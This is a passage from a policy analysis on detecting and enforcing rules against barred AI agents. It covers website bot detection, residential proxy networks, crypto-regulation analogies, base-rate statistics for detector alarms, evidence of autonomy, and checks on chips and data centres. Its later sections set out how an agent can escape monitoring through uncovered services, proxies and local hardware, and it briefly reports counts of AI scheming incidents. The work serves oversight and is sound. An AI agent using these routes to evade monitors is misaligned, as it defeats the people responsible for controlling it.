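Agents could end up concentrated at services that don't look for them, even if no operator is trying to avoid detection. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent sometimes went to other sites when a Cloudflare check left it waiting. An agent blocked by one shop may likewise try the next.

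The inspector can lose track of an agent in four ways. Some services cannot detect agents, and others could but gain from the traffic. Some companies sell anonymity, and some countries impose no duty on their companies or don't answer requests from abroad.

### Websites that let bots through

DataDome's annual test is the largest measurement of how many websites stop bots. In June 2026, the company sent ten kinds of bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites in 15 industries. The bots included simple scripts, programs posing as known AI services, tools with forged browser fingerprints and automated versions of real browsers. Help Net Security reports that they connected through residential addresses in the United States, Canada and France. A site that blocked only data-centre addresses would therefore have missed them.

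65.3% of these sites stopped none of the bots. About 500 sites, or 2.4%, stopped all ten. According to DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026*, only 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser, the kind that most resembles an agent. Sites with more traffic did about as well as those with less.

DataDome has a commercial interest in finding that websites are poorly protected, and its report ends by inviting readers to test their own sites. Nobody has independently audited the figures, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*.

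DataDome's test also recorded only whether a site blocked or challenged a bot, so it missed sites that recognised a bot and let it in. It covered homepages, where sites have the least reason to turn anyone away, and left out login, account and payment pages. The share of popular sites that would detect nothing during a whole purchase is therefore probably lower than 65.3%. Small sites, which the test did not include, may well be worse at detecting bots.

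The share of sites that stopped every bot fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. The 2026 test added more advanced bots, which could explain the last drop. The share that stopped no bots rose from the 61.2% that DataDome (2025) reported, which the harder bots would explain less easily. The sample also grew by more than 4,000 sites, so the 2025 and 2026 results may not be comparable.

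Large network firms could close some of this gap. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Cloudflare could check at most that share, because a site can use it for faster delivery without turning on its bot controls. The free controls also missed most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' test. Basic filtering doesn't satisfy everyone who has it. Rijo reports that about 60% of DataDome's customers already use a delivery network with such filtering but still pay for DataDome's product.

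### Services that gain from agents

A shop earns the same from a pair of headphones whether an agent or a person buys it. DataDome itself warns that blocking all AI traffic can cost a business revenue. A site that advertisers pay per view has another reason not to check its traffic closely, since it might find that some of its viewers are software.

Nobody seems to have measured how many services recognise agents and keep quiet about it. DataDome's test cannot distinguish these services from ones that did not notice the agents. The telecom carrier that knowingly let automated traffic continue shows that such services exist.

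Some sites have begun to charge AI visitors for access, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026). Charging leaves payment records and gives a site a reason to identify agents, because it can only bill visitors it recognises. But a site that charges also has a reason to oppose any rule that would drive paying agents away, and an operator who doesn't want to pay has a new motive to make an agent look human.

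This gap is easier for the inspector to close than the others. A law can require a service that already scores its visitors to keep the scores and give them to her, but a service that has never checked its visitors has no scores to hand over.

### Companies that sell anonymity

Companies that run residential proxy networks let an agent connect from a household's internet address. If the inspector asks the internet provider whose address it is, she may get the name of someone who has never heard of the agent but owns a cheap streaming box that relays the agent's traffic.

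Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes devices that join these networks through malware installed before sale or through apps with hidden proxy code. Other apps openly pay people to share their connection. Ordinary commercial agents also use residential proxies, so a proxy address alone is not evidence that an operator is breaking a rule.

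Estimates of the size of these networks vary widely. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the tracking firm Spur counted about 11 million addresses in October 2025 for NetNut, one of the largest networks. Google estimated in July 2026 that NetNut had at least 2 million devices. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* gives 33 million exit points a month. The figures probably differ partly because home connections change address, so one device can account for many addresses over a month.

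Residential proxy networks also overlap. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* counted nearly 79 million addresses across six providers in 90 days and found 46% of residential proxy addresses in more than one provider's pool.

Two actions in 2026 tested whether authorities and large companies can shut such networks down. In January, Google disrupted IPIDEA, a Chinese company that sold access under 13 brands, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month. Google removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's software from its Android platform.

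Customers apparently moved to NetNut, which an expert quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026) said "gained significant popularity after the IPIDEA takedown". On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, while Google disabled the accounts NetNut used to control devices and set Android to switch off apps containing NetNut's software.

Layer3 Intel found that 78.8% of NetNut's most recently active addresses had reappeared on other proxy networks within 14 days, and that customers of one competitor, Bright Data, could still reach 28% of all NetNut's addresses. It estimates that about 1.06 million addresses left the market altogether, beyond normal turnover.

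Some of these addresses may not have moved, because the overlap that IPinfo found means many devices were probably in several pools before the takedown. Google offers another explanation from its experience with IPIDEA, where an operator who loses devices buys capacity from competitors and resells it. In both cases, Google could have reduced NetNut's own pool by millions of devices, as it believes it did, while customers could still find household addresses elsewhere.

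Some hosting companies rent out servers and ignore complaints about what their customers do. They are difficult to count, partly because such a company may rent its machines from an ordinary provider under an unremarkable name. An inspector can then complain to that provider, which may shut the server down, but the company that ignores complaints still holds the customer records she needs.

### Countries without duties or answers

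No international body rates countries on how they supervise AI agents. Crypto exchange supervision is the closest comparison, because exchanges also serve customers anywhere and can choose where to register. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its rules to crypto firms in 2019.

By April 2026, FATF assessors had rated 149 countries and territories on these rules. FATF (2026) reports in its July update that one complied fully, 51 largely, 64 partially and 33 not at all. Only 62 (42%) met or mostly met the requirement to supervise crypto firms, while 87 (58%) did so for international cooperation. These ratings cover whether a country has the necessary laws and powers, so the share that would answer an inspector's request in time is probably smaller.

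FATF also tracks its own members and other countries with large crypto markets, which together account for about 97% of the global market. It selected these countries for their membership or market size, and some have weak rules. Even if they all had strong rules, their market share would be a misleading measure of coverage, because an operator who wants an exchange that doesn't check customers' identities will look for one in the remaining 3%.

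Exchanges can also serve a country's residents from abroad. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) explains that the standards require a country to license firms created there but let it decide whether to license foreign firms that serve its residents. In the 2026 survey, 39 of 114 countries with licensing rules said those rules covered certain foreign firms as well as local ones.

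Some unlicensed exchanges hold accounts at licensed ones while posing as individual customers. An inspector who traces an agent's money to a well-run exchange may therefore get the verified name of someone fronting for an unlicensed exchange, while the agent's operator, a customer of that exchange, stays hidden.

A country that bans a class of AI agents would still have to find the ones that operate anyway, as countries that ban crypto firms do. The survey found 21 countries that prohibit crypto firms outright, and 16 of them reported taking some action against firms operating illegally, up from 9 of 17 the year before. FATF's summary nevertheless says that countries with bans have not progressed in taking such action, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

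### One task, stage by stage

Suppose a barred agent spends ten days buying headphones from online shops for its operator to resell. The table shows which companies could hold a record at each stage and how easily the operator could do without those companies.

| Stage | Who could hold a record | Substitute | When a cooperating company is hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloud provider | A host that ignores complaints, or the operator's own computer | Rarely, though a model provider may also have records |
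| Network address | Internet provider | A residential proxy | Rarely |
| Account | Email provider, shop | A service with weaker checks, or no account | When the task needs a verified account, such as one at a bank |
| Payment | Card issuer, card network | Another issuer, or stablecoins where the shop takes them | When the shop takes only cards |
| Target site | Shop, its network firm | Another shop | When only one service will do |

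Operators have the most alternatives when choosing hosting and network addresses, so checks there will mainly catch those who are careless or not hiding. They have fewer ways to pay. An operator can change cards or use someone else's, but if a shop takes only the major cards, every purchase goes through one of a handful of card networks. The network will have a record of each payment but may have no sign that an agent made it.

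The target site matters most when the agent can't use another one. Hundreds of shops sell ordinary headphones, so the inspector would need most of them to keep useful records. If the agent resold tickets that only one company sells, that company's detector alone would cover every purchase. An agent that buys goods also needs a delivery address for ten days of parcels.

An agent that only reads public pages needs just a computer, a network address and some websites, and each of these can be replaced. How well a country can enforce a rule therefore depends on what the barred agents do, as well as on how many companies cooperate.

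### Duties on a few large companies

The table suggests starting with services for which operators have few alternatives. Card networks, stablecoin issuers, large network firms and app stores are few enough to supervise, and many foreign services depend on them. For example, Android disabled apps with NetNut's software on certified devices worldwide, without each country having to pass a law first.

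A government could require network firms to run agent detection by default, keep the scores for a fixed period and answer lawful requests from inspectors. This requirement would cover many small sites that will never buy a detector. It would also strengthen firms that critics already call gatekeepers, and keeping scores on human visitors would need a basis in privacy law.

Strict intermediaries also encourage people to build alternatives. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. Such a coin works among people who accept it, but the agent buying headphones could not spend it at an ordinary shop, so the duty on large intermediaries would still limit what that agent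 could buy.

### Refusing traffic and payments

Companies that cooperate can also refuse to deal with those that don't. FATF lets countries treat all crypto firms from places without effective licensing as higher-risk. Countries have gone further against unlicensed foreign crypto exchanges, moving in stages from public warnings to removal from app stores, loss of access to domestic banks and criminal prosecution. A government could take similar steps against a host or proxy seller that ignores lawful requests about agents, since these companies also need customers to find and pay them.

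Refusing the traffic itself is harder to justify. Google notes that people whose devices have joined a proxy network may find their own visits flagged or blocked. These networks include tens of millions of household addresses, so a site that blocked them all would turn away many innocent people. Because addresses move between households, a list that was accurate last month would also block some households that had never had an infected device. A site would do less harm by challenging visitors at checkout than by blocking them from the homepage.

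FATF also puts pressure on countries through its grey list, which names those that have serious gaps in their controls and have agreed to fix them under closer monitoring. Foreign banks tend to examine business with a listed country more carefully, which gives its government a reason to act. A similar list for AI agents could name countries whose companies routinely ignore requests.

It is unclear how much such a list would achieve. FATF's crypto update does not test whether grey-listing improved the supervision of exchanges. The share of assessed countries that largely comply rose from 29% to 34% in a year, but this could also be due to FATF's training and guidance, or to the larger set of countries assessed. Grey-listing also relies on banks needing foreign banks to make cross-border payments. A hosting company does not depend on foreign websites in this way, so its government might feel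 little pressure. The pressure could also fall on many businesses with no connection to agents.

### Asking another country for evidence

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one country asks another to obtain evidence. The request usually passes through central authorities in both countries and has to satisfy both countries' laws. These checks protect people from improper demands, but the process can easily take longer than a service keeps its logs.

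The inspector should therefore ask for preservation first and disclosure later. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already lets its members ask one another to preserve computer data quickly, before a full request arrives. Preservation reveals nothing about the operator, so a country can agree to it with less risk to privacy. A preservation request does not help if the service never collected the data or if its country has not joined the convention.

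Financial regulators also have faster channels. FATF reports that supervisors of crypto firms exchange information directly and, where they can't, sometimes go through the Egmont Group, a network of national units that handle reports of suspicious transactions. An inspector of AI agents would need counterparts abroad to do the same, and most countries would first have to decide which office should take that role.

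### What the travel rule achieved

A common standard could make operators traceable even when their agents act through several companies. The crypto "travel rule" is a precedent. When a customer of one exchange sends money to a customer of another, the rule requires the first exchange to pass on specified information about both people. An equivalent for agents might require companies such as browser hosts to label each visit with an identifier that leads to the customer responsible. The identifier could be included in signed requests.

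FATF's annual surveys show how quickly countries passed laws for the travel rule.

| Survey | Countries with a travel-rule law | Countries counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% |

Legislation spread fast, but the latest rise in the share of countries that have it is partly due to the survey counting fewer countries in 2026. The share rose by ten percentage points, while the number of countries with legislation rose by six. The 109 countries counted also exclude those that did not reply, which FATF assumes made no progress. The 91 countries with legislation are 44% of all 205 countries and territories in FATF's network, though some of the others ban crypto firms and have less need for the rule.

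Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had not issued a finding or taken action against a firm over the travel rule. FATF's summary describes this as "almost half", but 55 of 91 is 60%. Among members of MONEYVAL, a European body that monitors controls on money laundering, about 81% require crypto firms to register or hold a licence, but the travel rule operates in only about 46%, according to the AMLP Forum.

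FATF's figures measure what countries have enacted and enforced, not whether the rule reduced money laundering. FATF reports continued abuse of offshore exchanges and of direct transfers between wallets that no company manages, which the rule does not cover. Of 66 countries that rated these direct transfers, 58 considered them high-risk. Only 31 of 133 countries collect figures on such transfers, so it is difficult to tell how much activity the rule pushed into them.

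A travel rule for agents would probably develop similarly, with several years between the first laws and regular enforcement. It would also have the same gap, because an agent running on its operator's own computer, like a wallet that no company manages, has no intermediary that could attach an identifier. A website could close that gap only by refusing visitors without an identifier, which for now would exclude nearly all of its human customers.

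## What an alarm or a silence proves about compliance

Even a service that cooperates fully will only send the inspector a list of flagged visits, which will sometimes be empty. To judge what a flagged visit or an empty list proves, she has to know how rare the agents are, how often the detector makes mistakes and which services it covers.

### Why most alarms can be false

In an illustrative million visits to a group of shops, agents make 5,000, or 0.5%, somewhat more than the 0.2% of visitors that Packer counted. The detector flags 95% of the agent visits (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of all other visits (its false positive rate). It raises 4,750 true alarms and 9,950 false ones (1% of the other 995,000 visits), so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is only 32%.

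The inspector is looking for agents that her rule bars, not for all agents. Suppose only ten of the million visits come from barred agents, and that a detector could recognise them with the same recall.

| Visits by the agents sought (illustrative) | False positive rate (illustrative) | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
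| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

A detector that cannot tell barred agents from permitted ones would do even worse, because it would also flag the permitted ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in 600 would come from a barred agent.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate has to be. In the example, the detector can wrongly flag only about one visit in 100,000 if half its alarms are to be right.

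### When a second signal helps

An alarm changes the odds that a visit comes from a barred agent:

Odds after the alarm = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, each alarm multiplies the odds by 950. They start at about 1 to 100,000, so a single alarm raises them only to about 1 to 105 and is of little use by itself. If a second check with the same error rates also flags the visit, the odds rise to about 9 to 1, which makes the two alarms strong evidence together.

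This works only if the two checks make mistakes for unrelated reasons. A person whose privacy extension changes the browser's headers may also fail a check of the browser's properties. If half of the people wrongly flagged by one check also fail the other, about 500 false alarms remain and the precision is under 2%. Repeated alarms have the same weakness. Someone with an unusual browser who visits a shop every day for a month can set off 30 alarms with the same cause.

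A long list of suspicious features may amount to a single piece of evidence. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that they could drop 15 of their 17 features of visitors' behaviour without missing any agent in their tests. They explain that Playwright, the software controlling the agents' browser, does not produce the pointer and scroll events that a physical mouse does. Many of the features measured that one fact in different ways.

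Evidence from another company is more likely to be independent. For example, a card network's record that it issued a token to an agent's wallet does not depend on how the browser looked to the shop.

The strength of the evidence should determine what the inspector does next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses to ambiguous signs of a violation, ranging from a request for clarification, through focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to temporary pauses and partial penalties. When fewer than 1% of alarms are correct, the inspector could ask the shop to preserve its logs, but questioning every flagged customer would bother about 1,000 innocent people to find nine or ten visits. At odds of 9 to 1, she has good reason to request an account's records. She would still need more evidence before penalising anyone, since one in ten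 of those accounts would belong to someone who had done nothing wrong.

### What small tests hide

A false positive rate of 0.1% is easy to assume and hard to demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human visits, the highest false positive rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

FP-Agent got its perfect score on the 20% of the data that Wang and colleagues had held back for testing, which included about 109 human sessions. A detector with a false positive rate of 2.7% could still make no errors on that many sessions. At that rate, it would raise nearly 27,000 false alarms in the example with 5,000 agent visits, and only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

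Even this limit is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes independent visits, but each student in the study did the tasks several times. If one student's sessions ended up in both the training and the test data, the detector had already been trained on that student's typing.

*Proof-of-Agentness* has a smaller test, with 24 human visits from just four people. All four of its classifiers recognised every visit as human, but with so few visits the true false positive rate could still be nearly 12%.

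Small tests limit claims about recall too. Choudhary and colleagues missed none of about 154 agent sessions in each test, but they acknowledge that the true recall could be as low as 97.6%. They also report a lower limit of 99.984%, based on 22,990 predictions without a miss. But these predictions cover only 2,299 sessions, because ten trained versions of the detector scored each session and every score was counted. Nearly half of the sessions also belonged to the pool that supplied the training data.

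A tester would need about 3,000 human visits without an error to show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000, ideally by different people, to show that it is below one in 100,000. A large network firm has that much traffic, but it would have difficulty establishing, without relying on the detector, that every visitor was human.

### What silence rules out

Now suppose the inspector examines a random sample of 3,000 visits with a detector whose recall is 50%, and it flags none of them. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of visits by agents:

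Upper limit = 3 / (visits sampled × recall) = 3 / (3,000 × 0.5) = 0.2%

This result helps her judge whether agents are common, but it is almost no help in detecting rare ones. If ten visits in a million came from barred agents, she would find none of them in the sample 98.5% of the time. She would need to sample about 600,000 visits to lower the limit to ten in a million.

The limit also depends on the detector's recall, and that figure probably comes from tests on well-known agents. If the detector recognises only 5% of visits by privately built agents, the limit for those agents is 2%, ten times as high. Both limits apply only to the services she sampled.

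Suppose detectors cover 40% of services and catch an agent on half of its visits to them. An agent that picks a service at random for each visit has a 20% chance of being caught each time. Over ten visits, it escapes with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, but an agent that uses only uncovered services always escapes.

The 11% also assumes that the detector has an independent chance of recognising the agent at each service. "Half the time" could instead mean that it recognises half of all agents everywhere and never recognises the rest. An agent visiting ten randomly chosen services would then escape about 50% of the time, and more visits would hardly change this. The table shows how often an agent escapes over ten services in each case.

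| Services covered (illustrative) | Recall there (illustrative) | Random services, fresh chance each time | Random services, half of agents never recognised | Only uncovered services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 0.6% | does not apply | 100% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.6% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | no such services |

Better detectors won't catch an operator who uses only services that lack them. DataDome found that most of the popular sites it tested stopped none of its bots, which suggests that such services are easy to find. Similarly, Baker and colleagues argue that someone trying to hide a violation from checks on data centres will choose to face the weakest check, so the whole system is about as likely to catch them as that check is.

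How much silence should reassure the inspector therefore depends on how likely she thinks operators are to avoid covered services. Suppose she initially believes there is a 50% chance that a barred agent is active. If such an agent would choose ten services at random, silence lowers this to about 10%. If there is a one-in-three chance that it would avoid covered services, silence lowers her estimate only to 29%. If it would certainly avoid them, her estimate should stay at 50%.

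### Automation is easier to see than autonomy

Whether an agent breaks the inspector's rule depends on how closely a person supervises it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator (who works closely with the agent), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from what the agent can do and where it runs. The same model in the same browser could therefore buy headphones while its user approves each order or only watches, and the shop might record identical clicks.

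Choudhary and colleagues expected agents to be detectable by their pauses while the model reasoned, and designed four features to measure this. All four proved unnecessary, and they conclude that their detector is better understood as identifying "automation pipelines" than an agent's thinking. An ordinary script that controls a browser through Playwright would presumably leave many of the same signs. Their test can't show whether it would, because they simulated the bots instead of recording real ones.

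*Proof-of-Agentness* recorded visits by real scripts. Its classifiers sometimes confused scripts and agents, but never confused either with people. One classifier labelled 47 of 360 script visits as agents, while another made no mistakes. Scripts and agents that used the same tools had identical connection fingerprints.

A website could test for a language model directly. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes a challenge in which the visitor reads a report of roughly 800 words and answers a question about it. Eight models got 96.5% of the answers right, with median times between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4%. A person would take minutes to read the report, so a correct answer within seconds is decent evidence that a model took part. However, a script can take over once a model has passed, and an agent posing as a person could decline the challenge. A correct answer doesn't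 show whether anyone is supervising the model.

Evidence of autonomy has to come from signs that a person was present or absent, such as dated payment approvals, stretches of human typing, and the timing of an agent's actions over several days. If an agent needs its user's approval for every order and the user sleeps eight hours a night, no orders will arrive during those hours. If the agent ordered at random times, the chance that 20 orders would all miss that eight-hour period is (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%. A regular gap therefore suggests that a person, or perhaps just a schedule, controls the timing. Orders throughout the night suggest that nobody is approving them one by one, unless a business has staff approving them in shifts.

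For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems outside human control. They rate continuous activity at a pace no person could sustain as a weak sign, because it is easy to mimic. They also found that as an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A user who approves everything each morning without reading it would still produce a complete approval record.

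The inspector's task would be easier if the rule required operators to keep a dated approval for, say, every 24 hours that an agent runs. The inspector would then only have to show from the footprint that the agent was active for three days, and the operator would have to produce the approvals. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state an agent's level of autonomy. These could also help, since 40 orders in a minute from an agent certified as needing approval for each one would be a good reason to investigate. Neither measure would ensure that the person read what they approved.

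### Checks on chips, data centres and developers

Many proposals for verifying rules on AI start with the computers that run it. Baker and colleagues propose checking that developers accurately report what their large computing clusters do, that the reported uses comply with the rules, that known data centres have no unreported uses, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

They describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The methods based on people could start fairly soon, but the researchers expect that the technical ones could still be circumvented until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

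| Evidence | What it could show about an agent that ran for days | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Footprints | When and where it acted, and through which accounts | Services without detectors; approvals given privately |
| Model provider's records | How long it ran, its instructions, perhaps its approvals | Agents on their operators' own hardware; dishonest or incomplete records |
| Checks on chips and data centres | Which models and code a large cluster ran | Small-scale use; much of the technology does not exist yet |
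| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether a company knowingly ran it | Operators with few or no staff |

Outsiders can collect at least some footprint evidence without a developer's cooperation. This matters if, as Bollinger and colleagues argue, AI companies and governments may lack incentives to monitor every model and share what they find. They cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analysed over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming in about six months. The monthly number rose almost fivefold. Outsiders can therefore find incidents, but the count doesn't measure how often they happen, because users choose which conversations to share. Some of the rise could come from people using AI more or sharing more conversations.

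They also recommend watching traffic to the companies that run advanced models. An agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning, and one interviewee called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary developers send a lot of the same kind of traffic, so looking for rare agents in it would again produce many false alarms. An agent that runs entirely on its operator's hardware sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues consider public information "complementary, not primary", and do not think it can on its own detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

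One argument for verifying upstream is that footprints exist only when an agent uses someone else's service. Baker and colleagues note that checks on public AI products would miss non-public deployments, such as a large disinformation operation or unsafe internal research. They class public information, along with satellite images, as a less robust supplement to their six methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips because finding secret data centres appears difficult. It also warns that it may be very hard to build checks that withstand highly capable AI adversaries. This is probably even harder for a website's bot detector than for a guarded data centre.

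The upstream argument is convincing for rules on how large developers train and deploy their models. It is weaker for the inspector's rule because a threshold meant for large users would miss most agents, as it would with identity checks on cloud customers. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of high-end chips running for months, and leave most smaller uses out of scope. An expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that running an advanced model takes at least 8 to 16 chips in standard configurations, and at least 72 in some designs. A single barred agent could stay far below the scale of those checks while leaving records at every shop it uses.

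The inspector can also use footprints to test whether a developer's records are complete. Suppose the developer gives her its logs of every agent session. She takes a random sample of 300 visits with the developer's valid signature from the records of several websites, and looks for each one in the logs. If all 300 are there, the logs probably omit less than 1% of the signed visits to those sites. Even if agents are rare, this test won't produce many false alarms, because the signatures already identify the visits. If some visits are missing, she can ask about those specific sessions. The test would not reveal agents that the developer ran separately without signatures. For those, she would still need checks on its computers or an employee willing to talk.
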